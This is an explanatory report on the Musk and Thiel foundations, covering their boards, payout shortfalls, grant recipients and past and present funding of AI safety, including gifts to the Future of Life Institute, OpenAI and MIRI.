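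The Fund's returns confirm some connections between these organisations. Bajraktari was the commission's executive director before the Fund hired him to run SCSP, which continued much of the commission's work. Tom Kalil, a former White House science official, earned $283,250 as the Fund's chief innovation officer in 2018. He later advised the White House science office under Biden while still working for Schmidt Futures.

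On its 2021 return, the Fund answered "no" to questions about whether it had agreed to pay a government official or had tried to influence legislation. Neither answer contradicts the press reports, because the money for the White House staff went through another non-profit, the Federation of American Scientists, and a think tank can publish policy advice without lobbying in the legal sense.

There is therefore strong evidence of access, but only weak evidence that Schmidt's money changed any particular policy. Many politicians in both parties already wanted the US to spend more on AI to stay ahead of China, and might have done much the same without him. His conflict of interest continued after the commission, because he still invests in AI companies and holds one of the two votes at a foundation that pays for advice on how the government should treat them.

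## Who runs the Musk and Thiel foundations, and do they fund AI safety?

Elon Musk and Peter Thiel gave money to AI safety when few other rich donors had heard of it, but their foundations' recent tax returns show little sign of such giving. The Musk Foundation listed no AI safety grants in 2023 or 2024. The Thiel Foundation spent only $3.4 million on all its charitable work in 2024, so it can't have been a large funder of AI safety that year.

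### The Musk Foundation's board

The Musk Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2024 lists three unpaid directors. Musk (president) and Jared Birchall (secretary and treasurer) each work one hour a week, and Matilda Simon works six minutes.

Musk has only one of the three votes, but Birchall and Simon are unlikely to join in outvoting him. Both work at the family office that manages Musk's personal fortune, and Birchall heads it, according to Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), an Italian translation of an article in The Economist. Musk is also the only manager listed on the return as a major donor. He gave the foundation 178,000 Tesla shares, worth $73.9 million, on December 31, 2024.

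The same three people ran the foundation in 2025, as Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*, reported for Fortune.

The Musk Foundation spent $420,031 on running costs and taxes in 2024, less than 0.1% of what it gave in grants. The only contractor it paid more than $50,000 was Catalyst Family Office, which received $64,746 for accounting. Nobody outside the foundation knows how it chooses its grants. Recipients compare Musk's relaxed style to that of MacKenzie Scott, a donor he has criticised, according to Internazionale.

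### The payout, worked through

The Musk Foundation's 2024 return shows how the required payout works in practice.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average value of securities | $8,853,957,818 |
| Plus average cash | $191,903,066 |
| Less 1.5% cash allowance | $135,687,913 |
| Investments subject to the 5% rule | $8,910,172,971 |
| 5% of that figure | $445,508,649 |
| Less tax on investment income | $286,195 |
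| Plus a grant that a recipient returned | $1,000,000 |
| **Required payout for 2024** | **$446,222,454** |

The foundation spent $474.4 million that counted towards the payout, but $421.8 million of it went to clear the shortfall from 2023. That left $52.6 million to count towards 2024. Although its total spending was $28 million above the 2024 minimum, the foundation still had to pay out $393.6 million by the end of 2025.

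The Musk Foundation was in a similar position a year earlier. Its *Form 990-PF* for 2023 shows that it began that year with a $234.4 million shortfall and spent $236.6 million, only $2.2 million more than it needed to clear the shortfall.

| Return year | Required | Spent | Still owed at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $18.4 million | $10.2 million | None, because of surpluses from earlier years |
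| 2022 | – | – | $234.4 million |
| 2023 | $424.0 million | $236.6 million | $421.8 million |
| 2024 | $446.2 million | $474.4 million | $393.6 million |

All this is legal, because the foundation cleared each earlier shortfall by its deadline. The delay has arguably left more money for charity, since the foundation's assets rose from $9.5 billion to $14.7 billion during 2024, mostly because its shares gained value. But the shares could also have fallen, and charities that need money today don't benefit from waiting.

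The pattern probably continued in 2025. The foundation gave away nearly $400 million that year, Tronco reported, while its assets grew to about $16 billion. It needed $393.6 million of that giving to clear the 2024 shortfall, which left very little for its 2025 requirement. The 2025 requirement was probably larger than the shortfall. For example, if the foundation's investments averaged $12 billion over the year, the requirement would have been about $590 million.

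### Where the grants went

The 2024 return lists 55 grants worth $474.3 million. None has AI safety as its stated purpose, and none of the named recipients works mainly on it.

| Recipient | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation, a schools charity | 3 | $370.0 million | 78% |
| Fidelity Charitable | 2 | $35.0 million | 7% |
| All others | 50 | $69.4 million | 15% |

The other 50 grants went to causes such as disaster relief, medical care and housing. The largest was $7.2 million to Baylor Scott & White Healthcare in Texas. The XPRIZE Foundation received $5.5 million for work on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

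The grant closest to AI is $2.1 million to Scroll Prize, which runs a competition to read burnt Roman scrolls with machine learning. The return lists its purpose as coding education, but the recipient's work makes it an "other AI" grant. Four university grants, worth $5.7 million in total, are unclear. They include $3.25 million to the University of Texas at Austin for "university operations and programs" and $1.5 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even if all four grants had gone entirely to AI safety, they would have been about 1% of the year's giving.

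The 2023 list has no AI safety grants either. The Foundation received $137.1 million of the $236.6 million granted that year, XPRIZE $54 million and Fidelity Charitable $25 million. Much of the rest went to schools in south Texas, near the launch site of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

The evidence for 2025 is thinner. Tronco named four recipients (The Foundation, Fidelity Charitable and two organisations in Memphis), which together received about $345 million. The remaining $50 million or so could include an AI safety grant.

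The payments to Fidelity Charitable, about $80 million over the three years, leave a bigger gap in the evidence. AI safety groups could have received some of that money without appearing on the foundation's returns.

### The Foundation

The Foundation runs Ad Astra, a small school near Bastrop, Texas, and plans to add a university eventually. It shares a post office box in Austin with the Musk Foundation.

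Fortune (2023) reported that its trustees in December 2023 included Birchall; Steven Chidester, a tax lawyer at Withersworldwide; Ronald Gong; and Gong's colleague Teresa Holland. Gong prepares the Musk Foundation's tax returns at Catalyst Family Office. The Musk Foundation also paid Chidester's firm, under the name Withers Bergman, $77,296 for legal services in 2020.

These ties matter because a grant to an organisation that a foundation or its insiders control generally doesn't count towards the payout requirement unless the recipient spends the money soon afterwards. The Musk Foundation counted its grants to The Foundation in full, so it evidently doesn't consider that it controls The Foundation. It has a formal case, because Birchall is the only one of those four trustees who also sits on the Musk Foundation's board. But the other three seem unlikely to defy Musk, since their firms have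 worked for his foundation.

The Foundation has spent very little of the money. According to Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026), a critical blog post based on the charity's returns, The Foundation received Tesla shares worth $407.3 million in the year to June 2025, sold none of them and spent $767,579. Its net assets rose from $269.9 million to $779.8 million. Siviq also lists the $269.9 million figure, along with $5.0 million of land and buildings. The Foundation has therefore put more into the school than its operating costs show, but the total is still small compared with its assets.

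The school plans to have 48 pupils. At the 2025 rate of spending, The Foundation's assets would last about a thousand years. It would spend much faster if it soon built the university, which could easily cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But The Foundation is a public charity, so it has no minimum payout and can hold the shares for as long as its trustees like.

### Do the grants serve Musk's interests?

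The New York Times found that about half of the Musk Foundation's donations in 2021 and 2022 had some link to Musk's businesses, partners or family, as Hetzner (2024) reported for Fortune. One recipient was a Texas county where debris from one of Musk's rockets had fallen.

The Economist made a similar criticism in October 2026. One of its examples was a $55 million gift to a children's hospital, tied to a fundraising flight on a SpaceX rocket. According to Internazionale, The Economist also calculated that more than 58% of the roughly $1 billion the Musk Foundation gave from 2020 to 2024 went to an organization called The Foundation.

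Some of the 2025 grants fit the same pattern. The foundation gave $9.4 million to Regional One Health for patient care and $5.9 million to Slingshot Memphis, an anti-poverty group. Both are in the Memphis area, where Musk's AI company, xAI, runs large data centres.

These links do not show that the grants were bad. A hospital can treat patients with the money whatever the donor's motive, and many companies support charities near their sites. Musk regards his companies as his main contribution to humanity and has said that giving money away well is very difficult. That might explain why he gives slowly, but not why so much of the money goes to a charity whose trustees are his associates.

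### Musk's earlier AI giving

The Musk Foundation lists AI safety among its causes on its 33-word website, according to Internazionale. Musk's reputation as an AI safety funder comes mostly from older gifts.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced that Musk had donated $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. This donation clearly counts as AI safety money. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, some of it from Open Philanthropy. In March 2023 Reuters, citing the European Union's lobbying register, described the Musk Foundation as the institute's main funder. That was probably out of date, because the institute is not on the foundation's 2023 or 2024 grant lists and in 2021 had received a far larger cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum.

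Musk also helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. He said he wanted a safer alternative to Google's AI work, but OpenAI mainly built AI systems, so his gifts to it fit better under "other AI" than AI safety.

Estimates of how much Musk gave OpenAI have fallen over time. In March 2023 he said it was about $100 million, and two months later he told CNBC it was around $50 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded, and said in his complaint that he had given more than $44 million. OpenAI had said that year that he gave less than $45 million. By January 2026 his lawyers were using a figure of about $38 million in their damages claim.

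Only part of that money appears in his foundation's returns. Mark Harris reported in The Guardian in 2019 that the older Musk Foundation (EIN 77-0587507) gave about $25 million directly to non-profits from 2002 to 2018, nearly half of it to OpenAI. That would be at most $12.5 million, about a third of the $38 million. Musk probably gave most of the rest through donor-advised funds or paid it himself.

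The older foundation merged into the current one in 2020, bringing $71.7 million in assets, according to the Musk Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for that year. It also transferred a credit for having given $8.6 million more than required in 2016. That was OpenAI's first full year, so a large gift to it could explain the surplus, but the return does not list the recipients.

The new foundation's first grants had nothing to do with AI. In 2020 it gave $5 million to Khan Academy, an online education charity, and $5 million to a Boston hospital for Covid-19 vaccine research.

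### The Thiel Foundation's board and budget

Thiel chairs his foundation's board. The other directors in 2024 were Blake Masters, Jason Camm and Matthew Alexander, according to ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*. ProPublica lists David Wheelock as president but not as a director, so the president may not have a vote on the board.

Two long-serving directors, Sonia Arrison and Ajay Royan, were on the 2023 list but not the 2024 one. Royan co-founded the investment firm Mithril Capital with Thiel. Alexander, who had been treasurer and secretary, became a director in 2024.

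Thiel has only one of the four votes, but the others are unlikely to overrule him because he is the founder and at least two of them have worked for him. Masters was chief operating officer of Thiel's investment firm, Thiel Capital, before running for the US Senate in 2022, and Camm has been its chief medical officer.

The foundation is much smaller than the other four. It had $45.2 million in assets at the end of 2024, about 3% of the assets of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. It received no donations that year. Its charitable spending fell to $3.4 million, from $11.2 million in 2014, and was the lowest in ProPublica's figures, which go back to 2011.

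ProPublica's summary does not itemise the grants, but at most $3.4 million could have gone to AI safety. That total had to cover all the foundation's charitable work, including its best-known programme, the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to skip or leave university and start their own projects. It probably also covered much of the $290,000 the foundation paid two programme managers. Even the full $3.4 million would have been less than 8% of what Good Ventures gave to AI safety in the year to June 2023.

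Some fellows start AI companies, but a fellowship for one of them would normally count as other AI.

### Thiel and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Thiel's connection with AI safety predates Musk's. In 2006 he offered $100,000 in matching funds to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. Yudkowsky was among the first to argue at length that a machine much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. The organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

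MIRI's list of its largest donors showed a total of about $1.6 million from the Thiel Foundation. That is less than Good Ventures now gives some AI safety groups in a year, but it mattered a great deal to MIRI, which had few other large donors at the time. The grants seem to have ended by about the mid-2010s. OpenAI also named Thiel as one of its backers when it launched in 2015, but it is unclear how much he actually paid.

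Thiel has since become one of the AI safety movement's best-known critics. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he argued that fear of disasters such as runaway AI could lead people to accept a world government with the power to stop technological progress. He considers stagnation a serious danger in itself. According to press reports based on recordings, he gave private lectures in San Francisco later that year in which he cited Yudkowsky as an example of someone who might bring about such a government.

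Yudkowsky wants governments to halt development of the most advanced AI by international treaty, so Thiel is right that the proposal would need strong enforcement. But Yudkowsky supports most other technology and makes an exception for AI because he expects it to kill everyone. They therefore disagree mainly about how likely that is and whether governments would give up the enforcement powers once they had them.

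Thiel made these arguments about a decade after the grants seem to have ended, so they may not be the reason he stopped giving.
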